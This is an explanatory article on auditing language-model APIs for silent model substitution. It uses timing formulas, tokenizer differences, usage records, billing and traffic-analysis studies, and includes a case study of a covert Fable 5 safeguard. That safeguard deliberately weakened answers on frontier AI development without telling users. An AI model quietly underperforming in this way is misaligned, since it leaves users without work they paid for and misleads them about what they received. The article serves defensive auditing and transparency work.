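# Detecting a switch between AI models from response time, token counts and the bill

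## How a request reaches a model, and what the customer can observe

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. The most capable ones need expensive hardware, so most customers rent them. The customer's software sends a request over the internet to a provider's application programming interface (API), names a model in that request, and receives an answer. The provider's software determines which model runs, and it may not be the one named. A provider may have several models available, some much cheaper to run than the one the customer requested.

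A customer who suspects a switch can study the answer itself, as much of the research does, but this method can fail. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell the output of four open models from that of quantized copies, which store the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. Accuracy stayed close to 50%, which is what guessing would give. This weakness explains the interest in side channels, which are observable features of a response, other than its content, that carry information about how the provider produced it. Every paying customer can observe at least three: how long the answer takes, how many tokens the provider reports, and what the provider charges.

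### From prompt to answer

Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, often a word or part of a word. A fixed procedure called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens before the model processes it, and model families often have different tokenizers. The model then works in two phases, prefill and decode (Patel, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026, *Mind the Delay*). During prefill it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and keeps the intermediate results in memory. During decode it generates the output one token at a time, because each new token depends on all the tokens before it. Decode therefore takes longer per token than prefill.

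Many current models also generate a lot of text that the customer never sees, in the form of reasoning tokens, while working towards an answer. OpenAI's developer documentation says a model may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens, depending on the problem. The API does not return the reasoning text, but OpenAI bills the tokens as output and gives their number in the usage record, the part of an API response that reports input, cached, output and reasoning tokens. (Cached input is prompt text that the provider has already processed and can reuse, usually at a lower price.) In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), reasoning tokens accounted for a median of 94.7% of spending across the benchmark runs with reasoning switched on.

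Two quantities describe the timing. Time to first token is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first visible token of the answer. Output speed is the number of tokens per second once generation has begun. Engineers who run servers often define time to first token more narrowly. For example, Patel and colleagues count the wait for a free place on the machine plus the prefill, and stop at the first token of any kind. For a customer, the delay also includes any hidden reasoning before the visible text, which can make up most of it.

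Providers usually process several customers' requests together on one machine. This is called request batching, and it changes each request's speed. In modern serving software, a new request can join while others are still being answered, and its prefill then competes with their decoding. Patel and colleagues point out that the same query to the same model on the same hardware can therefore have very different delays. A provider can also change what the customer observes through chunked delivery, which releases several tokens at once instead of each as the model generates it, or padding, which adds delay, bytes or counted tokens so that different responses look alike.

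### Why the model makes a difference

Output speed depends on the size of the model and on the hardware, so a small model usually writes faster than a large one from the same provider. But a jump in speed alone doesn't show that the model has changed, because customers can also pay for faster output from the same model. Anthropic's *Pricing* documentation, for example, lists a "fast mode" for some Claude models, with up to 2.5 times the output speed at twice the standard price.

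Tokenizers give steadier evidence of a switch. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it warned that a new tokenizer could turn the same text into roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. In *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, the programmer Simon Willison counted the tokens in the Opus 4.7 system prompt (the standing instructions that Anthropic gives the model). He got 7,335 with the new tokenizer and 5,039 with the one in Opus 4.6, a ratio of 1.46. Both models had the same price per token, so the same text cost more to send to Opus 4.7.

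The amount of reasoning differs far more than that. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded 461 reasoning tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 11,749 from Google's Gemini 3 Flash on the same competition mathematics problem. Both models reached the correct result, and their visible answers were almost the same length, at 562 and 586 tokens. The 25-fold difference in reasoning tokens is obvious in the usage record, but someone who read only the answers would have had little reason to suspect it.

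Providers charge separately for input, cached input and output tokens, and prices differ widely between models. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, eighty times the $0.10 and $0.50 it charges for Claude Haiku 5.5 on prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. The 16 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider offers a particular model) in *KBF* (2026), a paper on auditing such services, had input prices from $0.05 to $5.00 per million tokens. A gap this large gives a provider a motive to switch models, but it could also help the customer detect a switch, provided that the bill reflects the model that ran.

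### Model A and model B

This example quantifies these differences for two invented models, A and B. A customer requests model A, but model B may answer instead. The prompt text is the same in both cases. Start-up is the time before the model begins generating.

| | Model A (requested) | Model B (may answer instead) |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 0.8 s | 0.4 s |
| Output speed | 60 tokens per second | 120 tokens per second |
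| Prompt, by the model's own tokenizer | 1,000 tokens | 1,080 tokens |
| Reasoning tokens | 600 | 100 |
| Visible answer | 300 tokens | 300 tokens |
| Price per million input tokens | $10 | $2 |
| Price per million output tokens | $50 | $10 |

B's prices are those Anthropic charges for Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the example is close to real prices. It is simplified, because two models are unlikely to write answers of exactly the same length, and even if they did, their tokenizers would be unlikely to produce the same count. With these figures, the customer waits nearly eleven seconds for A's first visible word, mostly because of hidden reasoning, and just over one second for B's.

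Real values also vary from request to request. When Chen and colleagues sent the same query to the same model repeatedly, the number of reasoning tokens differed by a factor of up to 9.7. If A behaved like that, some of its answers could take 200 reasoning tokens and others well over 1,000, so a single low count would be weak evidence of a switch. Costs vary along with token counts. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) sent 30 competition mathematics problems to Claude Sonnet 5, five times each, without setting how much the model should reason. The median call cost about $0.041 and the most expensive cost $0.533, thirteen times as much. Part of that spread arose because some problems are harder than others, but all of it came from one model under one set of instructions.

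### Four arrangements behind the same symptoms

If a customer asks for A and the response looks more like B's, the provider may be delivering what it advertised. Some products are openly sold with a router, which is software that chooses which of several models will answer each request. GPT-5, for example, sends each request to a fast model or to a deeper reasoning model, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models. An answer from B is not a breach when the customer has bought a product like this.

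A fallback is a rule that sends a request to another model when the first is overloaded, fails or can't be used because of a safety filter. Because the rule applies only under those conditions, B's answers should cluster, for instance at busy hours or around sensitive topics. A router that sorts requests by difficulty would instead send B the easy ones at any hour.

Substitution means serving a different model from the one named to the customer, without saying so. Cai and colleagues list the likely stand-ins: a smaller model of the same family, a quantized copy, a variant with extra training, or a model from another family. The obvious motive is to save money while charging for the better model, but they also describe a provider that moves requests to a less busy variant when the requested one is under heavy load. This works like a fallback, but it counts as substitution because the customer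 isn't told. Even a substitution that may be harmless in intent can do real damage, for example to a researcher who publishes findings about A based on answers from B. Some substitutions would be harder to detect through the side channels than others. A quantized copy of A keeps A's tokenizer, so the prompt token count would not change, and speed would be the most likely thing to change.

A provider may switch only some requests. The routed share is the fraction of requests that the other model answers. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) treats small shares as the hard case and the economically relevant one, since they save the provider money while leaving most responses untouched. If B answers one request in ten, the other nine responses are genuine, and the customer has to look at many responses because no single one can reveal the practice. Detection is also harder because honest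 providers run the same model in different ways. They choose different settings for randomness and repetition and add their own standing instructions, often without documenting them. *API-TAIL* deals with how those choices affect the wording of answers, but instructions that make a model brief or long-winded also change token counts and response times.

In the remaining arrangement, the provider or the customer's own software runs A with less reasoning effort, and no other model is involved. OpenAI's API has an effort setting that ranges from none to max, but the default and the accepted values depend on the model. Moon found that responses from the GPT-5.6 models were marked as medium effort when the request left the setting out. Anthropic's documentation gives high as the default for Claude Fable 5. Moon therefore argues that a buyer purchases a dated contract and not just a model name,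 with the requested model, the served model and the effort setting as separate terms. Effort visibly affects spending. In *The Reasoning Tax*, GPT-5.5's reasoning share on a set of graduate-level science questions rose from 76.7% at high effort to 85.5% at the next level up.

A customer who looks only at the delay can easily mistake reduced effort for a switch. Suppose A uses 100 reasoning tokens instead of 600. The visible answer arrives much sooner and the charge falls, as might happen if B had answered. But A's tokenizer still counts 1,000 tokens in the prompt and the text still arrives at about 60 tokens per second, which both suggest that A answered.

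Response time and token counts from a single request can't show whether a router, a fallback or a substitution led model B to answer instead of model A, because B's speed and tokenizer are the same in each case. The charge can differ, because a provider that conceals the switch has to bill at A's prices, while an open router may bill at B's. Otherwise, the cases differ only in what the provider told the customer.

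### Three observers

Someone who watches the encrypted connection between customer and provider, such as an internet service provider or an eavesdropper on the local network, can see the time, size and direction of each data packet, but not the prompt, the answer, the usage record or the bill. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten models, reduced each to 168 statistics about its packets, and trained a classifier to name the model. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on the ten models) was 97.7%, where guessing would give 10%. However, they ran the models, all of them openly available, on their own server, and the classifier had seen labelled examples of every candidate. The result may not carry over to a commercial service with unknown models and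 fluctuating load. Grouping tokens does not necessarily prevent attacks based on packet data. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes an attack that infers the topic of a prompt from packet sizes and timings, and it worked on providers that release tokens in groups.

A gateway is a third-party service that resells or forwards access to models from several developers. Its operator, or an investigator with the power to demand its logs, has much better evidence of a switch than the customer does. Complete logs contain the model name the customer sent, the provider and model to which the gateway forwarded the request, and any second attempt after a failure, so any switch made inside the gateway is recorded. Switches made after the request leaves the gateway don't appear in its logs. For example, if the developer serves B under A's name, the gateway's log will still list A.

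The customer can read the text, time the response, and check the usage record and the bill. From here on, "the observer" means the customer unless a sentence names one of the other two. Of the customer's side channels, response time is the only one the customer can measure without relying on the provider. The provider reports the token counts and the charge, and *Token Inflation* (2026) distinguishes two forms of dishonesty that can affect these figures: substituting the model and reporting more tokens than the model used. An unusual token count may result from either, or it may have an innocent cause.

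The customer can choose what to send. A probe is a request sent to measure the service. The customer can repeat it at different hours, vary its length, or send it to a reference endpoint, a service known to run the named model, for comparison. *KBF* took its reference measurements through the gateway OpenRouter, with the provider fixed for each model and fallback routing turned off so that an overloaded provider could not pass the request to another one unnoticed.

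## Checking what the provider discloses about routing

Before measuring anything, a customer should read what the provider has disclosed about which model produced each answer. Sometimes the provider names the replacement model, which settles the question. Otherwise, the customer can at least check the stated model against response times, token counts and charges.

### What the response records about the model

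An API response usually has a model field, whose meaning depends on how the provider fills it in. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Refusals and fallback*, the field in Anthropic's API names the model that produced the returned message, even if that was a fallback. Another provider's software might copy the name from the request, in which case the two names would match whichever model ran. A match therefore means little until the customer knows which method the provider uses.

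A mismatch between the requested and reported model names can be harmless. Customers often request a model by a general name, which the provider translates into the identifier of a particular version. Software that compares the two names needs a list of the identifiers that belong to each model, or it will report switches that never happened.

OpenAI's API has also returned a system_fingerprint, a short code for the server configuration that handled the request. The code doesn't name a model. A new code shows that OpenAI changed something, possibly the model or just the software or settings around it.

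A gateway can rewrite any of these fields. Encryption protects the response between the developer and the gateway, and again between the gateway and the customer, but the gateway decrypts it in between. A gateway may have an honest reason to edit the model field, such as using one naming scheme for models from many developers. A dishonest gateway could buy an answer from model B and write "A" in the field. Unless the developer signs its responses cryptographically, the customer can't tell from the field alone which model wrote the answer.

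On September 10, 2026, Anthropic claimed that the Chinese company Moonshot AI silently forwarded requests for its Kimi models to Claude and displayed Claude's answers as Kimi's, according to the Japanese site Timewell. This remains an allegation. In July, before this claim, Moonshot had denied practising distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. China's foreign ministry called the accusations against Chinese companies a smear. If the claim is true, Kimi's users were told that Kimi had written the answers and were given no notice that Claude had.

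Documentation, release notes and system cards (the safety reports that developers publish with new models) describe what may happen to requests in general, but they can't show which model answered a particular request. They also go out of date. For example, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, biology requests that its safety filters caught went to Claude Opus 4.8, but they now go to Claude Opus 5. A customer who may later need to prove what a provider promised should save a dated copy of the relevant pages.

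### The GPT-5 router

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025 as one product with several models behind it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a router chooses between a fast model and a deeper reasoning model based on the conversation's type and complexity, the tools it needs and any explicit instruction, such as "think hard about this". Once a user reaches a usage limit, a mini version of each model takes over.

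In its launch post, *Introducing GPT-5*, OpenAI presented a single system that could respond quickly or think for longer depending on the question, so that users wouldn't have to choose. It also planned to merge the underlying models into one.

This disclosure covers the product as a whole, so a user who has read it still doesn't know which model answered a particular question. ChatGPT subscribers also pay a flat fee and get no usage record, which leaves response time as their main side channel. The router makes response times harder to interpret. OpenAI trains it continuously on signals such as how often users switch models by hand, so the same prompt may go to a different model a month later even though neither model has changed. A customer who sends hundreds of probes in an afternoon may also reach the usage limit and cause a switch that the probes then detect.

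OpenAI has also used routing for safety. In September 2025 it announced that ChatGPT would pass some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. A subscriber who had picked GPT-4o could then receive an answer from a different model, so the name in the menu no longer reliably showed which model had replied.

### Fable 5 and the hidden safeguard

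Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model for vetted partners. Fable 5 came with classifiers, automatic filters that check each request for dangerous topics. Press accounts differ on what happened to the flagged requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described an automatic handover to Opus 4.8 for certain cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation requests. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* described requests that Fable 5 "would quietly reroute" to a lesser model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, likewise wrote that people building their own AI would silently get a less capable model.

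The original system card describes two separate arrangements, which the second and third accounts conflate. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the passage as it stood before Anthropic revised it. Requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation triggered a visible intervention. Requests about building frontier language models, such as work on training infrastructure or chip design, triggered a hidden one. For these, according to the card, "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model." Fable 5 would still answer, but less well. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) also distinguishes open redirection of cybersecurity and biology requests from deliberately weakened answers on AI development. The hidden intervention therefore involved no switch of model, and Anthropic disclosed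 it at launch in a 319-page document but did not tell users when it was affecting their requests.

The card listed three ways to weaken an answer. Anthropic could modify the prompt, add "steering vectors" (adjustments to the model's internal activity while it runs), or apply parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training a small number of its parameters. All three would be hard to detect through side channels, because the tokenizer and the price per token would stay the same. A truthful model field would also still name Fable 5. Lengthening the prompt might raise the input token count, if Anthropic counted the added text. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect only about 0.03% of traffic, so most customers would not have encountered it.

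The objections came within hours. In Goldman's summary, critics on social media felt that a tool should either do what the user asks or say that it won't. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected that Anthropic would still use its top model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, thought the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

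Anthropic gave several reasons for restricting these requests. Its commercial terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and the company was concerned about speeding up developers who might lack comparable safeguards. A spokesperson also told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the restriction protected an American and allied lead in advanced chips and the software that runs on them. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduced a statement in which Anthropic gave a separate, practical reason for keeping the restriction secret. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust takes longer, whereas it could aim an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner with few false alarms.

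Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. From that week, requests about frontier model development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 like the others, and API customers would receive a reason for each refusal. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the revision on June 11, two days after release. Willison welcomed the visibility but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

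### Where flagged requests go now

Anthropic's help pages for Fable 5 and 5.1 and for Opus 5 and 5.5 list the models that requests are currently routed to. These pages apply to Anthropic's own apps, where automatic switching is on unless the user turns it off.

| Requested model | Offensive cybersecurity | Biology | Frontier model development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model |
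| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |

The user sees a notice that the model has switched, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. The menu then stays on the less capable model for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. The classifiers also examine everything the model reads, including files, web search results and saved memory. Two people can therefore type the same question and get answers from different models if one of them has attached a document that triggers a classifier.

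It is harder to establish how much legitimate work these rules catch. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* reported that most cybersecurity tasks go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's help page describes a narrower rule that covers offensive work, such as writing exploits and penetration testing, and leaves secure coding and source code scanning with Opus 5.5. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless security work can trigger the filters. Le Goff's *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %* says Anthropic later reported about 55% fewer blocks with Claude Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in its first tests. Le Goff also mentions an independent evaluation in which a request about hardening an application against attack still went to Opus 4.8. For a customer who tracks the routed share, a drop after a release like this would reflect the new filter settings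 and would not be evidence that the provider had stopped disclosing switches.

A genuine notice can be easy to miss. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by DeepLearning.AI, describes how this affected independent evaluators testing Fable 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Opus 4.8 answered the flagged prompts, but Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer. Evaluators who wanted only Fable 5's results had to search the logs and remove the tasks Opus 4.8 had done. Anyone who saved only the answers would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work, and might later have suspected a secret switch even though the logs disclosed it.

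### How Anthropic's API marks a fallback

Unlike the apps, the API refuses a flagged request and gives a reason instead of switching to another model, unless the customer has set up a fallback. The refusal arrives as a technically successful response, so monitoring software that looks for error codes will miss it. Evaluators who use Inspect, a testing framework from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can name fallback models when they start a test. If they don't, Inspect records the refusal and its category.

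Customers who want a fallback can let Anthropic choose the model or name up to three of their own. Anthropic confirms that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, is among the models with these fallbacks, and that a response served by another model gives that model's name in the model field. A "fallback" block in the content marks where one model's output ends and the next model's begins, and gives both names and the category of the refusal. The usage record lists the attempts, with separate token counts for each model. Anthropic doesn't publish each model's default fallbacks through its API, so customers have to learn them from these records.

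Software that checks only one of these places will sometimes give the wrong answer. After a fallback, Anthropic remembers for about an hour which model served the conversation and sends later turns straight to it. Those turns have no fallback block because no model declined them, so a customer who counts the blocks will underestimate the share of turns that were routed. The model field and the list of attempts still identify the model that served each turn.

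When the provider streams the answer, sending it piece by piece, the model name in the opening message can turn out to be wrong. If the requested model declines before writing anything, the opening message contains the fallback model's name. But if it declines partway through, the opening message has already gone out with the requested model's name, and the correction comes later in the stream. A program that saves only the name from the opening message would then wrongly attribute the whole answer to the requested model.

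Only a safety refusal triggers this fallback. When the requested model is overloaded, Anthropic's API returns an error and doesn't try another model. If responses through this API slow down or speed up at busy hours, a fallback isn't the reason, by Anthropic's account, and server load is the first explanation to consider. The same pattern at a gateway with its own overload rules would be a stronger reason to suspect a switch.

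### Using disclosed switches as labelled examples

When a provider discloses a switch, the customer gets a response labeled with the other model's name, which is otherwise hard to obtain. By collecting these responses over weeks, the customer can learn how a switch affects response time, token counts and the bill, then look for the same pattern in responses that carry no notice.

Suppose the provider of model A openly falls back to model B, and its usage record lists attempts as Anthropic's does. If A declines the prompt before writing anything and B answers it, the record would show 1,000 input tokens for A and 1,080 for B, which is how much the two tokenizers differ on the same text. It would also show B's 400 output tokens, made up of 100 reasoning tokens and 300 tokens of visible answer. Anthropic's sample record has the same structure, with 535 input tokens for Fable 5 and 412 for Opus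 4.8, though those figures seem to be only illustrative. A refusal partway through a streamed answer is less useful for comparing tokenizers, because the fallback model also receives the text already written, so the two input counts cover different text.

Timing needs more care because the delay in a fallback includes the time A takes to decline. B on its own would show its first visible word after about 1.2 seconds, with 0.4 seconds to start and 0.8 to generate 100 reasoning tokens at 120 per second. If A takes half a second to decline, the total is 1.7 seconds, and a customer who took this as B's normal delay would set the threshold too high for a provider that sends requests straight to B. Later turns in the same conversation avoid this error because they go directly to the fallback model. Output speed is easier to use because A has already declined before B begins to write. For Opus 5.5,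 the speed should change in the opposite direction. Help Net Security reported that it generates output more than 30% faster than Opus 5, so a biology request that falls back to Opus 5 should produce a slower answer.

These examples come from requests about exploits, viruses or chip design, which may need more reasoning and longer answers than the customer's ordinary work. If the customer compared them with everyday answers from A, some of the difference would come from the subject. Where the provider sells both models, a better comparison uses ordinary prompts sent to A and B by name, at the same hours and with the same effort setting. The customer also needs to check the effort setting in fallbacks, because a customer who names the fallback models can give each one different settings for reasoning and speed.

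The customer can then use the disclosed switches to test the rule learned from ordinary prompts. The customer hides the labels, applies the rule, and counts how many of the known fallbacks it finds and how many genuine answers from A it wrongly flags. A rule that misses most of the disclosed switches is unlikely to find undisclosed ones. If a gateway supplied the labels, the customer should repeat the comparison with responses bought directly from the developer, because the test would be unreliable if the gateway had rewritten the model field.

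## Measuring response time

The time between sending a request and receiving the whole answer has six stages. The request travels over the network, waits for a free place on a machine, and may wait again while a router chooses a model. The model then reads the prompt, generates any hidden reasoning and writes the visible answer. A customer can see only when the request left and when each piece of text came back, so the first five stages appear as a single delay before the first text arrives. The length of that delay depends partly on the model and partly on the network, the load and the provider's software.

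### The latency formula

The first four stages end before the model generates anything. A customer can rarely separate them, so it is simplest to treat them as one quantity, start-up. After that, the time depends on how many tokens the model generates and how quickly:

total time = start-up + (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) / output speed

The first visible token arrives when the model has finished reasoning, after the start-up time plus the reasoning tokens divided by the output speed.

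Model A generates 900 tokens at 60 per second, which takes 15 seconds, or 15.8 seconds including start-up. Its first visible token arrives at 10.8 seconds. Model B generates 400 tokens at 120 per second, which takes 3.7 seconds including start-up. Its first visible token arrives at 1.2 seconds.

The two totals differ by about 12.1 seconds. Reasoning accounts for 9.2 seconds, writing the answer for 2.5, and start-up for 0.4. This makes the gap harder for the customer to interpret, because the amount of reasoning also varies a great deal within one model. Output speed contributes less to the gap, but it doesn't depend on how long the model reasons, so it is usually the better measurement to compare.

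The formula assumes the model generates hidden and visible tokens at the same steady speed and never pauses to use a tool such as web search, so probes should run with tools switched off.

### Taking the measurements

The customer should request a streamed response, so that text arrives as the model writes it. The customer should then record, on the same clock, when the request left, when the first visible text arrived, and when each later piece arrived. Keeping one connection open between probes keeps the time needed to set up a new encrypted connection out of the measurements.

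A piece of text may contain several tokens. This caused errors for Carlini and Nasr (2024), who tried in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* to tell two prompts apart from the delays between encrypted packets. With Claude 3 Opus they succeeded only 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, because Anthropic's server sometimes put several tokens in one packet. Each token came in its own wrapper of about 150 bytes, so they could estimate the number of tokens from the packet's size. After that correction they could tell the two prompts apart every time. A customer has an easier task because they can read the text. They can count the tokens that arrived after the first piece and divide by the time between the first and last pieces. For model A, this gives about 60 tokens per second (300 tokens in 5 seconds), however the server grouped them.

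The prompt and the length of the answer should stay fixed, because timing depends on the subject as well as the model. Pouryousef and colleagues tested this by training a separate classifier for each of their ten models to sort responses into six kinds of request, such as summaries, code and mathematics. Using only the size and timing of the response packets, the classifiers were right 67.4% of the time on prompts they had not seen, compared with 16.7% for guessing. *Whisper Leak* reported that topics could be inferred in a similar way across 28 models. A tester can hold the answer constant by asking the model to repeat a given text word for word, as Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues (2025) did in *LLMs Have Rhythm* for one comparison of six small models. However, copying is unusually easy for a model, which can also affect its speed.

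Some services hold back the answer and send it all at once, so the customer can measure only the total time. The customer can still find the output speed by varying the length of the answer. If model A writes 100 tokens instead of 300, the total falls from 15.8 to about 12.5 seconds. Saving 3.3 seconds on 200 tokens implies a speed of about 60 tokens per second. At that speed, the 300-token answer took 5 seconds, which leaves 10.8 seconds for start-up and reasoning. The usage record lists 600 reasoning tokens, which take 10 seconds at the same speed, so start-up must have taken 0.8 seconds. This last step relies on the provider's count. If the record listed 660 reasoning tokens, start-up would come out at minus 0.2 seconds, which is impossible, so either the count or the estimated speed would have to be wrong.

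The number of reasoning tokens varies between real responses, so two probes are not enough. The customer can send many probes, plot total time against all output tokens, hidden and visible, and fit a straight line. The slope is the time per token, and the line's value at zero tokens is the start-up time. Switching reasoning off, where the model allows it, makes the points fall much closer to the line.

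Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, measured the time to first token by limiting the output to one token and timing the whole response. This works less well on a reasoning model, which may use up the limit before it writes anything visible. More than half of the APIs they tested also reported the server's own timing, often in undocumented fields. Subtracting that from the customer's measurement gives a rough estimate of the network delay, provided that the provider reports the server's time honestly and includes all of its work.

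Automatic retries can inflate the measured response time. Many client programs resend a failed request without telling the user, so a timer around the whole operation also counts the failed attempt and the pause before the next one. The customer can avoid this by turning off retries for probes or by logging when each attempt starts and ends.

Measurements of a reference endpoint should come from the same hours as those of the suspect service, ideally with the two sets of probes mixed in random order. Old measurements can be misleading. Carlini and Nasr learned the timing patterns of four commercial models on one day and tested them over the following month. The patterns for two Claude models remained reliable. Those for GPT-4 Turbo gradually became less useful, and those for GPT-3.5 worked for weeks and then suddenly did no better than guessing, presumably because OpenAI had changed how it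 ran the model.

### Why a mixture produces two peaks

Suppose B answers one request in ten. In a hundred responses, about ninety take around 15.8 seconds and ten take around 3.7. A histogram of those times has a tall peak and a small one, with little in between.

The mean does not reveal this, because its fall from 15.8 to 14.6 seconds would also occur if A had used 72 fewer reasoning tokens on average. The median and the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of responses finish, would both stay at 15.8 seconds. Engineers often watch high percentiles to catch slow responses, but a switch to a faster model shows up in the low ones. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026), a catalogue of gateway faults, lists the substitution of a cheaper variant among the faults missed by monitoring based on latency percentiles, status codes and error rates, though Pandey and Singh found no case documented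 well enough to include.

The coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, seems better suited because it measures spread, but a high value doesn't prove a switch. It is about 0.25 in this mixture, and model A alone would reach the same value if its reasoning averaged 600 tokens with a standard deviation of about 235. That variation is modest compared with the ninefold differences that Chen and colleagues recorded for identical queries. The coefficient also fails when the provider sends every request to model B, because the times are then no more scattered than before. The histogram still has one peak, but in a new place, so only a comparison with the reference endpoint would reveal the change.

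Two peaks can also blur into one. If A's reasoning ranges from 200 to 1,200 tokens, its total time ranges from about 9 to 26 seconds, and its tall peak flattens into a long, low hump. B's peak would still be to the left, but a few lengthy answers from B could fill the gap. A histogram of output speed avoids most of this problem, because the number of reasoning tokens doesn't directly affect speed. A's peak would stay near 60 tokens per second and B's near 120. Two equally large bell-shaped groups with the same spread merge into one peak when their standard deviation exceeds half the distance between their centres, which is 30 tokens per second here. If one group has only a tenth of the responses, its peak disappears at a smaller standard deviation.

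Clear peaks still don't prove that there are two models. Cached and uncached prompts can produce them, and so can two kinds of hardware.

### How well timing identifies a model

Alhazbi and colleagues first tested under controlled conditions, running 16 small open models on one graphics processor (GPU) and measuring the time between tokens. The averages ranged from 2.9 milliseconds for the smallest Llama model to 9.9 for the largest Gemma model, and within each family the larger models were slower. The distributions overlapped so little that a person could tell most of the models apart on a chart.

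Then they moved the client to Sweden and left the server in Qatar. The average gap between packets grew to between 57 and 176 milliseconds, and the distributions overlapped so much that they judged simple timing methods impractical over the internet. The longer route can't explain the larger average, because a constant delay doesn't change the gaps between packets. More likely, many tokens were arriving together. The models' averages stayed in nearly the same order, and the fastest and slowest models were the same. This suggests that average speed over a long answer can still help tell models apart when the connection makes the pattern of individual gaps unusable, at least on a server with no other users.

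For commercial services, the researchers used machine learning. They recorded traffic from ten models on the websites of OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral and computed 36 statistics from packet sizes and arrival times. The classifier's weighted F1 score combines how often its identifications are right with how many of each model's responses it finds. It was 85% on a different day, 74% on a different network and 71% through a virtual private network, which sends traffic through another server. The classifier tended to confuse models from the same company. The score for GPT-4o mini fell most when the network changed, and through the private network the classifier confused it with GPT-4. These errors matter for detecting a switch because a cheaper model from the same company is a likely substitute. The models tested are now old, and because the statistics included packet sizes, the scores don't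 show how well timing alone would identify a model.

The benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues reports results for timing separately from other traffic statistics. Its models had roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters, came mostly from the Llama, Qwen and Phi families, and ran on a server with two H100 GPUs. In a test with one response per model and prompt, the full set of 168 statistics identified the model 95.7% of the time. The 28 timing statistics alone reached 66.5%, while statistics about bursts, which are runs of consecutive packets in the same direction, reached 94.2%. Removing the timing statistics from the full set did not change the accuracy.

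Two-thirds is far better than the 10% that guessing would give, so timing carries information about the model. But most of the headline accuracy came from how the server packaged the text. A gateway that repackages the stream would probably replace the developer's pattern with its own. The result also depended on stable conditions. Rewriting the prompts cut accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%, and changing the temperature, a setting for how random the output is, cut it to as low as 75%.

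Pouryousef and colleagues warn that a chart of one model's response timing on different kinds of prompt can't separate the time spent generating tokens from the effects of serving and packaging. They describe the result as a fingerprint of the deployed system. Two models built on the same 14-billion-parameter base were easy to tell apart after one was trained further, while most errors involved two models with different architectures. A match with a known timing pattern therefore supports the claim that the same model is running in the same set-up, but a mismatch could come from a change in either.

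### Other causes of a change in timing

The formula shows how easily an ordinary change can imitate a switch. These figures apply it to models A and B in six situations.

| Situation | First visible token | Total time | Output speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, as defined | 10.8 s | 15.8 s | 60 tokens per second |
| B, as defined | 1.2 s | 3.7 s | 120 tokens per second |
| A with 100 reasoning tokens | 2.5 s | 7.5 s | 60 tokens per second |
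| B at half speed on a busy machine | 2.1 s | 7.1 s | 60 tokens per second |
| A in a paid mode, 2.5 times as fast | 4.8 s | 6.8 s | 150 tokens per second |
| A fails after 5 s, then B answers | 6.2 s | 8.7 s | 120 tokens per second |

In the third and fourth rows, model A with little reasoning and model B on a busy machine write at the same speed and finish within half a second of each other. More careful timing would not separate them in a noisy sample. The prompt token count would distinguish them if the provider reports it truthfully, because the two models use different tokenizers.

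### Prompt caching

A model can start generating sooner when the provider has already cached the beginning of the prompt. Gu and colleagues used that difference to find out which providers cached prompts in September and October 2024. For prompts that would not already be in a cache, they used 5,000 random letters separated by spaces. Common tokenizers turn each letter into one token, and the chance that two such prompts share even their first 15 tokens is less than one in 10^25. To try to produce a cache hit, they sent a random prompt up to 25 times, then sent either the same prompt again or one with the same first 95%. They collected 250 response times from attempted cache hits and 250 from new random prompts, in random order, and tested whether the attempted hits were faster. Their significance threshold was strict enough to make a false positive very unlikely.

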